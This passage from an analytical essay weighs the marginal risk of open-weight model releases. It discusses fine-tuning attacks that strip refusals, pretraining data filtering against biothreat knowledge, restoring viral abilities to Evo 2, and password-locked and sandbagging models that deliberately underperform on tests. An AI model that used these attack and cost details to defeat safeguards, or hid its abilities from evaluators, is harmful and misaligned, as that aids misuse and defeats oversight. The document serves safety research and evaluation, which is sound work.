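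Suppose the old and new models both cost $100, but only half of the 400 attackers who can pay have heard of the old one. If all 400 hear of the new one, the release adds 200 attackers even though it offers no new ability. A release by a famous company might have this effect.

Switching may be hard for practical reasons too. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise. A smaller model with the same test scores could therefore give the ability to people who couldn't run or fine-tune the larger one. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison leaves out such differences because it measures what a model adds only by test scores.

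### Where the distinction reappears

Whether fine-tuning reveals or confers an ability can matter to this calculation, because the answer may differ from one model to another.

If an attacker's training data would teach the dangerous skill to any model of similar general ability, an older model would work about as well, so releasing the new one adds little risk.

Releasing the new model adds much more risk if it learned the subject in pretraining and the older models did not. Attackers might then need $100 to bring out the ability in the new model but $10,000 to teach it to an older one.

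This gives someone who defends the distinction a better argument than the ones about a single model. But a latent ability that fine-tuning reveals adds no risk if the best alternative model has the same one, which is plausible when developers train on much the same web text. Fine-tuning can also add a lot of risk by conferring an ability, if the new model learns it from far less data than older models need. The added risk depends on how much it takes to get the ability from the new model and from the best alternative. Knowing what each model learned in pretraining helps us guess this before anyone fine-tunes them.

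The researchers attributed most of gpt-oss's biology gain to anti-refusal training and browsing. Attackers can presumably do much the same with Kimi K2 or Qwen3, so they could probably have got most of the gain from those models too. This is less certain for the gain from specialised biology data, because nobody trained those models on it.

### Performance against cost

Even a fair comparison can mislead if it measures each model only once. Take two invented models and suppose that evaluators spend the same amounts on fine-tuning each:

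| Spent on fine-tuning | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 50 |
| $100 | 63 | 54 |
| $1,000 | 65 | 63 |
| $10,000 | 66 | 70 |

As released, model A leads model B by 10 points. After $10,000 of training on each, B leads by 4. If the evaluators had spent the $10,000 on A alone, they would have reported that A led by 16 points, 66 to 50.

Model A might have gained less because its original training had already brought out most of what it could do, while model B had more latent ability or learned faster. We can't tell which from the scores alone. For someone deciding whether to release one of these models, it matters more which one reaches a dangerous level first and how much money that takes.

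That depends on the score at which a model becomes dangerous. Suppose B is already public, A is the new release, and 250 of the 1,000 attackers can afford $1,000. If the threshold is 62, A reaches it for $100 and B for $1,000, so releasing A raises the number of attackers with a dangerous model from 250 to 400, an increase of 150. If the threshold is 68, A doesn't reach it at any price in the table, so releasing A adds none. If A were already public and B were the new release, B would add no attackers at a threshold of 62 and 100 at a threshold of 68.

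Evaluators should therefore plot performance against cost for the new model and at least its strongest rival. A reader can then pick a level of danger, find the cost of bringing each model to that level, and work out how much the new model adds to the risk. A single score at the largest budget would leave out the 150 attackers whom A adds at the lower level.

Wallace and colleagues have already published partial curves for gpt-oss. One shows the model's biology scores over the course of training, and another plots its success on security challenges against the number of attempts. Neither curve shows cost in dollars, and the researchers did not plot a training curve for a competing model.

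Expressing everything in dollars would be difficult because costs vary between attackers. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would state these before an evaluation, much as medical researchers publish an analysis plan before a trial. Evaluators could then draw a separate curve for each kind of attacker, which would be more informative than one curve for an average attacker, since real attackers may not resemble the average.

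A full set of curves for every rival would be expensive, and OpenAI said it could not fine-tune them all even once. It would still be a large improvement to score the strongest one or two as released, after anti-refusal training, and after the same specialised training that the new model received. Evaluators would also have to report the uncertainty in each score. Some of OpenAI's tests had confidence intervals several points wide, and on such a test B's final 4-point lead could be chance.

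### More equal comparisons in 2026

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) come closest to treating models equally. They tested how well 21 open-weight models, of up to 8 billion parameters, kept refusing harmful requests after nine kinds of tampering, most of them forms of fine-tuning. For each combination of model and method, they searched through 40 configurations and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%.

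The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how fully, specifically and convincingly a model complies. After the most effective tampering, all 21 models scored above 0.74, including five that researchers had trained to resist it. Hossain and colleagues also averaged the scores across all the malicious methods to indicate how much searching an attacker might need to do. This gives a rough measure of elicitation effort, which most comparisons lack. However, the compute used still differs between models, because each of the 40 trials takes more compute on a larger model.

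TamperBench supports the assumption that attackers can remove refusals from practically any open model, so having easily removed refusals doesn't set a new release apart. But its main score measures whether a model complies, and a compliant model may still know too little to help. When the researchers removed the limit on how much general ability a model could lose, some models scored as very harmful but might have been too damaged to be useful in practice. The benchmark can't show whether gpt-oss would have kept its place if Kimi K2 had received the same biology training.

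Government testers have mostly compared open models with closed ones. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well in its tests as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The institute did not try to optimise its set-up for the open models, which it says probably understates their performance slightly.

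The institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later tested Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 and became the strongest open model on offensive cyber tasks. It also helped develop exploits without refusing, so anti-refusal training would have revealed little. An evaluator who kept using GLM-5.2 as the baseline after that would have overstated what the next open model added.

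These tests help identify the best existing alternative, but they measure the models without further training. Dombrowski and colleagues compared older open models after removing their safeguards. There is still no comparison of what the leading open models can do after the same specialised training.

### Small additions and a large total

Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of small additions can reach a dangerous total, which is easy to miss if we look only at each model's contribution. Bengio and colleagues likewise write that total risk can grow substantially "even if the marginal risk associated with each release appears acceptable".

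Suppose the ability costs $10,000 today, so 100 of the 1,000 attackers can afford it. Ten releases follow, and each lowers the price just enough for 30 more attackers to afford it. A regulator who allows up to 50 additional attackers per release would approve all ten, and the number who can afford the ability would rise from 100 to 400.

The regulator could avoid this by keeping the baseline fixed. The second release would then exceed the limit, because it brings the increase over the original 100 to 60. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the same choice, between a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, and one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and the paper recommends that they specify it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk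 Management* (2026) also warns that absolute risk could rise undetected across the industry if the baseline shifts.

Releases at about the same time create a different problem. Suppose two companies each publish a model that offers the ability for $100, when the best older alternative costs $10,000. If each company assumes the other will release its model anyway, each can truthfully say that its model adds no attackers, but together the two models add 300. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines when exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all the owners liable.

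The problem gets worse if companies count models they merely expect from competitors. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks already included comparisons with competitors, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but only if overall risk does not rise meaningfully and OpenAI's safeguards remain stronger than the competitor's.

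The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* objects to making marginal risk an institutional standard, arguing that it justifies unacceptable risk-taking. This objection seems too strong. If attackers can already get an ability for $100 from a model that nobody can recall, withholding another model that offers it on the same terms may protect very few people, and release decisions should take that into account.

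The total risk can be unacceptable even if one model adds little to it. A government deciding how much to spend on defences, or whether to halt a series of releases, needs to know how many attackers can afford to get the ability from any available source. Each attacker counts once, whether they can afford fine-tuning that reveals the ability, fine-tuning that confers it, or both.

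## Models trained without hazardous biology texts

Outsiders can only guess at what models such as gpt-oss and Kimi K2 learned in pretraining, because the developers don't publish their training data. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained their own language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on the same text without the biology most relevant to biological weapons. If an unfiltered model can answer a question and its filtered counterpart can't, the missing text is the likely reason. Researchers can then measure how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the knowledge.

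### Filtering the training data

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included a larger share of scientific papers and instructions. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text again to reach the same total.

The full filter had two stages. The first checked each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which another language model had drawn from papers on worrying topics. Any document with two or more of these terms went to a classifier, a small model that the researchers had trained to tell such papers from general biology. More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

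The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught, about 8% of the web documents and 9% of those in the final stage. The "weak" filter treated the web text the same way, but in the final stage it restored documents that the classifier labeled harmless. In tests, the word list caught about 98% of the documents it was meant to catch. But on the more varied of two test sets, fewer than half of the documents it flagged were real targets, so the filtered models' training data also lacked a lot of harmless biology.

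O'Brien and colleagues measured what was left with WMDP-Bio, a public test of biology knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Each question has four answers, so guessing scores about 25%. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare them.

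| Model | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | Average on four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering lowered the score on the harder version to roughly chance, with little or no loss of general ability. The filtered models still beat chance on multiple choice, which may reflect leftover knowledge or skill at guessing.

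The filtered models could also have scored low because they had seen too few multiple-choice questions in training. To check this, the researchers trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the word list flagged. Both models gained about 2 points, and the gap between them stayed at about 10 points. If unfamiliarity with the format had caused the gap, this training should have narrowed it.

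None of these models would be much use to an attacker. Even the unfiltered one got most of the questions wrong, and the researchers stopped training once it passed 50% on the full public test. The study is therefore more useful for comparing how hard different kinds of missing knowledge are to restore than for judging danger.

### Suppressed and absent knowledge under attack

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues used a method called circuit breaking to suppress hazardous knowledge in the unfiltered model after it was trained. The method trains small components added at several layers of the network. When the model processes hazardous text, these components push its internal activity in a direction unrelated to the original one, but they keep its activity on harmless text about the same. A second version also disturbed the model's internal activity during this training, to draw out the hazardous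 knowledge and train against it.

Before any tampering, circuit breaking and filtering were hard to tell apart. Circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more, and filtering did slightly better when the model rated each answer separately. But the researchers knew which models had latent knowledge and which had none, because they had made both kinds.

They then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers about the missing subject. The attack went through the papers twice, totaling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of text). Two runs changed all the weights, and two used low-rank adaptation. The filtered models substantially resisted the whole attack. O'Brien and colleagues put their tamper resistance at more than ten times that of the best methods applied after training, which attackers can usually undo within several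 hundred steps.

Models with similar scores needed very different amounts of training on the same papers, depending on whether the knowledge was suppressed or had never been learned. This is good evidence that the distinction between revealing and conferring a capability can predict how much training elicitation takes. *Deep Ignorance* extends Donoway and colleagues' finding from small models to a larger one, and to the kind of biology that worries regulators.

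The filtered models had one weak spot. Their multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far when the researchers disturbed the models' internal activity directly instead of fine-tuning them. Scores on the harder version did not, so the researchers suspect the attack brought out general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

Another experiment suggests that higher test scores may not always reflect greater knowledge. The researchers had a language model rewrite the biology papers with false information and mixed the results into the final stage of training, hoping to make the filtered models even harder to attack. Instead, the models' scores often rose. False information shouldn't teach a model correct answers, and the researchers think that the text's resemblance to real biology writing may have helped the models exploit patterns in the test. If so, some of the gains in such experiments may reflect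 test-taking rather than a capability that was revealed or conferred.

Claims of tamper resistance also have a poor record. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported a method that survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. According to O'Brien and colleagues, later tests by other groups found that it resisted such attacks poorly and damaged the model's other abilities. They acknowledge that stronger attacks on their own models probably exist too. The University of Oxford (2025) was less careful in announcing the results, stating that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities" even after further training. The experiment showed only that 305 million tokens of these papers did not restore the missing knowledge, and a model can still learn it from enough suitable text.

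### When nobody is attacking

O'Brien and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning with Wikipedia text instead of the biology papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the biothreat questions did not change.

Most people who fine-tune open models have ordinary purposes. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a circuit-broken model on its own paperwork and publish the result for other hospitals. The fine-tuning may unintentionally restore the suppressed biology knowledge, and the hospital will probably not test for it. An attacker could then download the hospital's version and use that knowledge without having to elicit it.

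Suppose 1,000 organisations fine-tune a model with a suppressed ability, and 50 of them publish their versions. If ordinary training restores the ability every time, all 50 public models have it without any effort from an attacker. If the developer had instead filtered the training data, and the Wikipedia result also held for these models, none of the 50 would have it.

This is a stronger reason to care about the distinction than anything in the gpt-oss case. The argument that the distinction doesn't matter leaves out everyone who fine-tunes for reasons other than attack, and those people can only bring out abilities the model already has. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that the effort required of attackers is still what matters, and that it has fallen to zero. But evaluators who estimate this effort by simulating a determined attacker would miss that, so they would also need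 to train the model on harmless text and test it again.

Filtering may not always give the same protection. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict hidden parts of protein sequences, with and without viral proteins in the data. They then fine-tuned their largest filtered model, which has 3 billion parameters, on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its predictions about mutations in viral proteins improved anyway, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model on one set of tests and 33% on another. The same fine-tuning helped the unfiltered model more, so the filter still made a difference.

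The contrast probably comes from what each filter removed. Someone who has never read about a particular experiment can't work out from Wikipedia that it took place. But viral and non-viral proteins follow many of the same physical rules, so a model that gets better at non-viral proteins may also get better at viral ones, even if a filter removed viral proteins from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise knowledge found in few documents, and poorly for general tendencies such as toxic language.

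### What the attack cost

The fine-tuning attacks took O'Brien and colleagues about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. That is 34 chip-hours, or $170 at $5 an hour. Maiwald and colleagues read the 17 hours as covering all four runs, and put one full run at about 10 chip-hours, or $50. A rough count supports the lower figure. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

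6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3.05 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

An H200 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak. If it averages 40% of that, the run takes about nine hours. By comparison, training one of the models from scratch took more than 15,000 chip-hours, which would cost over $60,000 even at $4 an hour.

Whether $50 pays for a complete attack is less clear. Maiwald and colleagues say 10,000 steps are enough to recover the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues report that their models still resisted the attack at that point. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, the $50 attack had not fully worked, and a complete one would cost more.

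Either way, the difference in computing cost is small in dollars, though large as a ratio. Undoing a safeguard that merely suppresses knowledge would cost about $1.50 at the same rate, if 300 steps are enough. Few attackers can afford $1.50 but not $50. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more.

O'Brien and colleagues put more weight on the cost of data. Their attack used papers that other researchers had already collected, and WMDP's creators reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. O'Brien and colleagues infer that good fine-tuning data could require tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help, and perhaps more for truly hazardous material. This estimate is rough because nobody has measured how good the data must be, but it shows that data accounts for most of the cost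 gap. Someone must find absent knowledge before fine-tuning can confer it, whereas recovering suppressed knowledge may require no special data, as the Wikipedia test showed.

The cost of a suitable dataset is also a less reliable barrier than the cost of computing, because once someone makes such a dataset public, later attackers have to pay only for computing.

### Supplying the information in the prompt

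An attacker who has the right documents may not need to fine-tune a filtered model on them. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the filtered models on each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The models did well when given the abstract, which shows that they could use facts from the prompt that they had not learned in training.

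Circuit breaking did better than filtering at keeping models from using hazardous text in the prompt, even when that text contained the answer, so the two methods complement each other. Models with both safeguards held up best across the attacks overall, but no combination withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then gave it the text.

How much this matters depends on the task. The researchers point out that a person who can search for a document could read it themselves, so the model may not help much. This is convincing for their own questions, which they designed to be trivial for a non-expert holding the abstract, but less so for work that requires combining hundreds of papers or applying them to a problem that none of them discusses. A model that reads well could help a good deal with that work even if its weights contain none of the facts.

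Extractable capability can be high even when a model's weights contain little knowledge of hazardous biology. For example, filtering the training data would not stop a model such as gpt-oss from browsing the web for it.

### Half the biology in gpt-oss

OpenAI's results with filtering were much less encouraging. gpt-oss trained on about half as much biology data as o4-mini, one of the company's private reasoning models, and still scored close to it. Casper and colleagues treat gpt-oss as an example of ineffective filtering and suggest that success depends on the details of the filter. They add that developers rarely publish those details, such as how much text they removed.

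Halving the data on a subject is very different from removing it. Suppose a fact appears in 200 documents. Discarding half leaves 100, which is probably plenty for a large model to learn the fact. A filter that catches 98%, as the *Deep Ignorance* word list did in tests, leaves only 4. A model's knowledge is unlikely to increase linearly with the number of documents, and removing the last few may matter more than removing the first hundred.

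The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the data, since gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate models that OpenAI built at different times. O'Brien and colleagues changed the data and held the architecture and the amount of training fixed, so their study is better evidence of what thorough filtering can do. The gpt-oss result suggests that a commercial developer may achieve less in practice. A statement that a developer filtered its training data is therefore not enough to show that the model lacks the ability, and an evaluator who assumes it is could seriously underestimate how easily an attacker can get it.

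### Restoring viruses to Evo 2

Evo 2 is an open-weight DNA model trained to predict the next letter of a genome, much as a language model predicts the next word. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data because they did not want to spread the ability to design viruses that cause disease in humans. Three groups have since tested how well this exclusion limits the model's abilities after fine-tuning on the missing data.

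Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on 110 genomes of viruses that infect humans. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on viruses that infect only bacteria. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts a sequence better. DNA has four letters, so guessing evenly among them would score 4. On 12 viral genomes that neither copy was trained on, median perplexity was 3.83 for the original model, 3.73 for the control and 3.55 for the copy fine-tuned on human viruses. The difference between the two fine-tuned copies was not statistically significant. The copy fine-tuned on human viruses reached 2.16 on its own training genomes, but much of that improvement could be memorisation.

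They also gave the models a prediction task about a virus that was absent from all their training. The fine-tuned model scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A tool built for the task scored 0.8. So fine-tuning restored some ability, but an attacker would have done better with the existing tool.

The result depends heavily on what data the attacker has. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, held out one viral species and fine-tuned Evo 2 on its close relatives. Within 50 steps, or 0.72 hours on one H100 chip, the model predicted the missing species about as well as the harmless DNA it had trained on. Predicting a held-out genus, the next level up in biological classification, was much harder. In one family of viruses, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity by about 20% but left it above the level for harmless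 DNA, and in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

Wei and colleagues then tested whether the filter had kept the ability out of the model. The original Evo 2 was almost useless at ranking the effects of mutations in human viruses, and its scores had a correlation of 0.034 with laboratory measurements. After 29 hours of fine-tuning on one chip, the correlation reached 0.164, close to that of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. But the researchers got 0.159 on nearly the same data without fine-tuning Evo 2, by using a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the model's internal activity with a few thousand labelled examples. They conclude that the original model already held relevant knowledge that its ordinary output did not show.

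Evo 2 probably does have some latent ability, but less than the probe's score suggests. The probe was trained on labelled measurements, so some of its success came from the labels. The researchers fitted a similar probe to Llama 3.1, a text model never trained on DNA sequences, and Evo 2's score was only about 53% higher, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.10 for Llama. So perhaps a third of Evo 2's score reflects what it had learned from genomes. Even this weaker result means that an ability can be partly latent in a model whose developers removed the obvious data for it.

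In March 2026 an AI engineer with no background in biology used Claude Code, a coding agent, to repeat the experiment by Black and colleagues. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that the work took one weekend and about $760, and that the agent never refused. Median perplexity on unseen viruses fell from 3.60 to 3.09, but with so few test genomes the drop was again not statistically significant. The engineer had one advantage over the original team, in that other researchers had by then published code for fine-tuning Evo 2.

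Righetti and colleagues think the misuse risk from the tuned model is probably low, since other public models already outperform it on relevant tasks. The experiment is more useful as evidence of how much expertise it takes to add a capability. Chan and colleagues had expected know-how to be one of the main obstacles, but coding agents are reducing how much of it people need. The need for data may remain an obstacle for longer. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, a well-known model of protein structure, cost about $1 million to train, while the public database it learned from took decades and about $12 billion to build.

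Much of the data on viral proteins is already public, and Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering it out of training offered little protection against someone who used that public data. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins brought even their largest model back to the level of its unfiltered counterpart for less than $80. It took at most 1.4 billion tokens, under half a percent of the 315 billion used in the original training.

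This fits poorly with a rule of thumb from the conditional analysis of model abilities, that if fine-tuning produces an ability with very little compute, the model probably already had it. The filtered protein models predicted viral proteins worse because they had not seen them, yet restoring the ability took little compute. They had learned enough about proteins in general to pick up the rest quickly. Needing little compute is therefore weak evidence that an ability was latent, at least when the model is already good at something closely related.

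### When the cost gap changes the risk

Suppose all 1,000 would-be attackers from the earlier example can spend $50. If suppressed knowledge costs $1.50 to recover and absent knowledge costs $50 to install, all of them can afford either, so filtering stops nobody. If installing absent knowledge also requires $20,000 of data, at most the 100 attackers who could afford $10,000 can install it, while all 1,000 can still recover suppressed knowledge. If someone then publishes the dataset, all 1,000 can install the absent knowledge again.

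Larger models can also widen the gap in computing costs. For a model 100 times the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, the same 300 steps would cost about $150 and the same 10,000 steps about $5,000. Many attackers could afford $150 but not $5,000. Maiwald and colleagues found that their larger filtered models also needed more tokens to recover, which would raise the $5,000 figure further. Nobody has tested whether this holds for language models as large as today's leading open ones.

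This all assumes that attackers can't switch to an equally capable model whose developer did not filter its data. Filtering by a single company may therefore do little to reduce total risk until the unfiltered models already released are too far behind to be worth using.

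## Models with an ability locked behind a password

Unlike the filtered biology models, which were known to lack certain knowledge, the models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* were known to have a hidden ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained each model to answer well if a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to restore its performance without the password. If fine-tuning raises the score to the level the model reaches with the password, it has very likely revealed the ability, because the model could already do the task before fine-tuning.

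Most fine-tuning experiments can't show for certain whether the model already had the ability. For example, Greenblatt and colleagues point out that when fine-tuning undoes a model's safety training, it may be bringing out hidden abilities or restoring ones that the safety training had removed.

### Unlocking with demonstrations

The researchers locked models of about 7 billion parameters on four main tasks: writing code, solving competition maths problems, explaining what is wrong with a faulty program, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Without the password, the coding model imitated the poor answers of Pythia-1B, which has about a seventh as many parameters. To unlock the coding and maths models, the researchers fine-tuned them on solutions written by GPT-4.

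On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred, probably because its answers are single letters, which carry less information than a worked solution and are easier to memorise. An attacker who needs only one good example would spend almost nothing on data, while someone trying to teach a filtered model the biology it lacks might spend tens of thousands of dollars on good data.

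The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When the researchers used solutions from Llama-7B, a weaker model, as demonstrations, the locked models overtook Llama-7B but often stayed well below what they could do with the password. Putting correct examples in the prompt didn't help, and guessing the password helped only when the guess was very close.

Unlocking also carried over to problems that the demonstrations did not cover. In maths, demonstrations from one subject area or one level of difficulty worked as well as demonstrations from all of them. On MMLU, the results varied by subject but were usually good. When the researchers locked one model on both code and maths, training on either task helped unlock the other. This mostly held even when each subject had its own password. But demonstrations from a subject the researchers had never locked did much less to unlock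 the others.

Later experiments gave similar results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team built models that sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed on tests, and another team tried to identify them. Training on a single correct demonstration fully restored the performance of every sandbagging model. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), Le, Tan and Williams-King password-locked eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the gap between the models' scores with and without the password.

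Le and colleagues recovered about as much without changing the weights. They edited each model's internal activity while it ran, and because the edit was the same for every question, it can't have supplied the answers. An edit based on primary-school science questions also restored hidden answers about hazardous biology. So someone may be able to unlock a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject without any material about it.

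In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) instructed four models to answer wrongly. They then recovered some of the suppressed performance by switching off a small share of each model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words. This lowered the models' accuracy under honest instructions by at most 1.25 points. Like the edit by Le and colleagues, switching off heads adds no knowledge, so the recovered performance is good evidence that the ability was already in the weights.

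### When the ability is there and nobody can get it out

Demonstrations may not exist for a task that no human or available model does well. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to tell good answers from bad ones. In their main version, the locked model wrote 640 answers, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times.

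Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and code critiques, as long as the weak model that the locked model imitated was good enough. It did poorly in maths when the weak model was Pythia-1B, which hardly ever solved a problem. It recovered nothing when the researchers had trained the locked model to produce random text whenever the password was missing.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes gives. The model wrote 32,000 answers over 50 rounds. If it is right 1 time in 100, it produces about 320 correct answers to learn from, but if it is right 1 time in a million, it has only about a 3% chance of producing any. All of these models could do the task with the password, but for someone without the password or any demonstrations, the ability was effectively absent. We would expect this if the only thing that mattered for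 misuse were how hard an ability is to get.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations can also fail to recover a locked ability. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) introduced a harder kind of locked model, which adds circuit breaking to the password. When Le and colleagues built one, fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap, even though the model scored within 4 points of its original level when given the password. In the biology experiments, ordinary fine-tuning undid circuit breaking quickly, so the result probably depends on the lock's design and the length of training. Still, an evaluator who fails to bring out an ability hasn't shown that the model lacks it.

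Attackers can keep trying to bring out abilities in open-weight models for years. According to *The Elicitation Game*, people have sometimes brought out latent capabilities long after a model's release. An ability that nobody can reach at release may become easy to reach once somebody publishes a better method. Conferring an ability can also become much easier, for instance when somebody publishes a suitable dataset, so there is reason to leave a safety margin for both revealed and conferred abilities.

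### Training 10 to 100 parameters

Donoway and several of the same colleagues had earlier tested how small a change to the weights could bring out an ability. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), they trained only a randomly chosen set of parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. The pattern held across several kinds of tasks and model families.

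A rough calculation shows why this is evidence that fine-tuning revealed the ability. If each parameter takes up 16 bits, 100 parameters can store at most 1,600 bits, or 200 characters of plain text, which is too little to hold a course in algebra. Most of what the model needed for the task must therefore have already been in the billions of parameters that the researchers did not change.

The argument is weaker for the 95% figure. Ten thousand parameters can store 20,000 characters, or about 3,500 words, enough for a useful list of facts. Even at 100 parameters, part of the gain may come from learning how to present an answer. Donoway and colleagues warn in their later paper that models learn the format of a task quickly, which can look like gaining an ability. They recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

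A similar argument applies to the number of training examples. Donoway and colleagues compare teaching a skill made up of many separate facts to collecting a set of coupons. If there are n facts and each example shows one at random, the expected number of examples needed to see them all is

n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

For 100 facts this comes to about 519 examples. A model that performs well after one example can't have learned all 100 facts from it. In experiments on tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning, *Bits That Count* (2026) found that bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level.

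This conclusion is harder to draw when comparing models of different sizes. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on 29 worked examples from DeepSeek R1 brought out substantial reasoning ability in a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, while versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved little or got worse. The large model may have had a latent ability that the small ones lacked, or it may have learned more from each example, as larger models tend to do.

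### Why large training runs tell us less

Training all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model can change 14 gigabytes of numbers, and hundreds of millions of words of training text can teach the model a great deal. If it then does well, it may already have had the ability, or it may have learned it during training.

Suppose an evaluator initially thinks an ability is equally likely to be latent or absent. Training 100 parameters would succeed 80% of the time if the ability is latent and 2% if it is absent. After a success, the chance that the ability was latent rises from 50% to about 98% (0.40 / 0.41). Full fine-tuning on a large dataset might succeed 99% of the time if the ability is latent and 90% if it is absent. A success would then raise the chance only to about 52% (0.495 / 0.945), so the evaluator would learn almost nothing about whether the ability was already there.

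These percentages are invented, but *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in real models. The paper studies behaviours that a model can produce but rarely does. In an earlier search through many prompts, some led Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, to claim it had run code when it hadn't, but none made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs.

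Kane and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of each behaviour, using low-rank adaptation and varying how many of the added parameters they trained. When they trained 5% of these parameters, the false claims about running code reached 64% of the level that full training produced, while the other two behaviours stayed at 0%. This gap between the behaviours closed when they trained all the added parameters, and the model learned nothing when they trained too few.

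Using the method as a test requires examples of the behaviour, so an auditor has to suspect it first, and the researchers haven't established how often the test gives a wrong answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* also found that unusually large gains after training could wrongly suggest that a model had been hiding an ability. Even with access to training, the team trying to identify the sandbagging models classified only two of five correctly.

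### Abilities that fine-tuning redirects

Some fine-tuning adapts an ability from pretraining, which falls between revealing a finished skill and building one from nothing. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) call such an ability a relevant capability. An ability is relevant to a new task if fine-tuning on a much smaller dataset can adapt it to give the right output for every fine-tuning example. It is strongly relevant if the adapted ability also works for the rest of the task, and weakly relevant if it doesn't.

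Suppose a model can count the letter *a*, and its developer wants it to count the letter *b*. In every fine-tuning example, *b* happens to appear exactly three more times than *a*. The model can get every example right by counting *a* and adding three, but this shortcut will fail on ordinary text. Its ability to count *a* is only weakly relevant to the new task. If it had learned to count any letter it was asked about, that ability would be strongly relevant.

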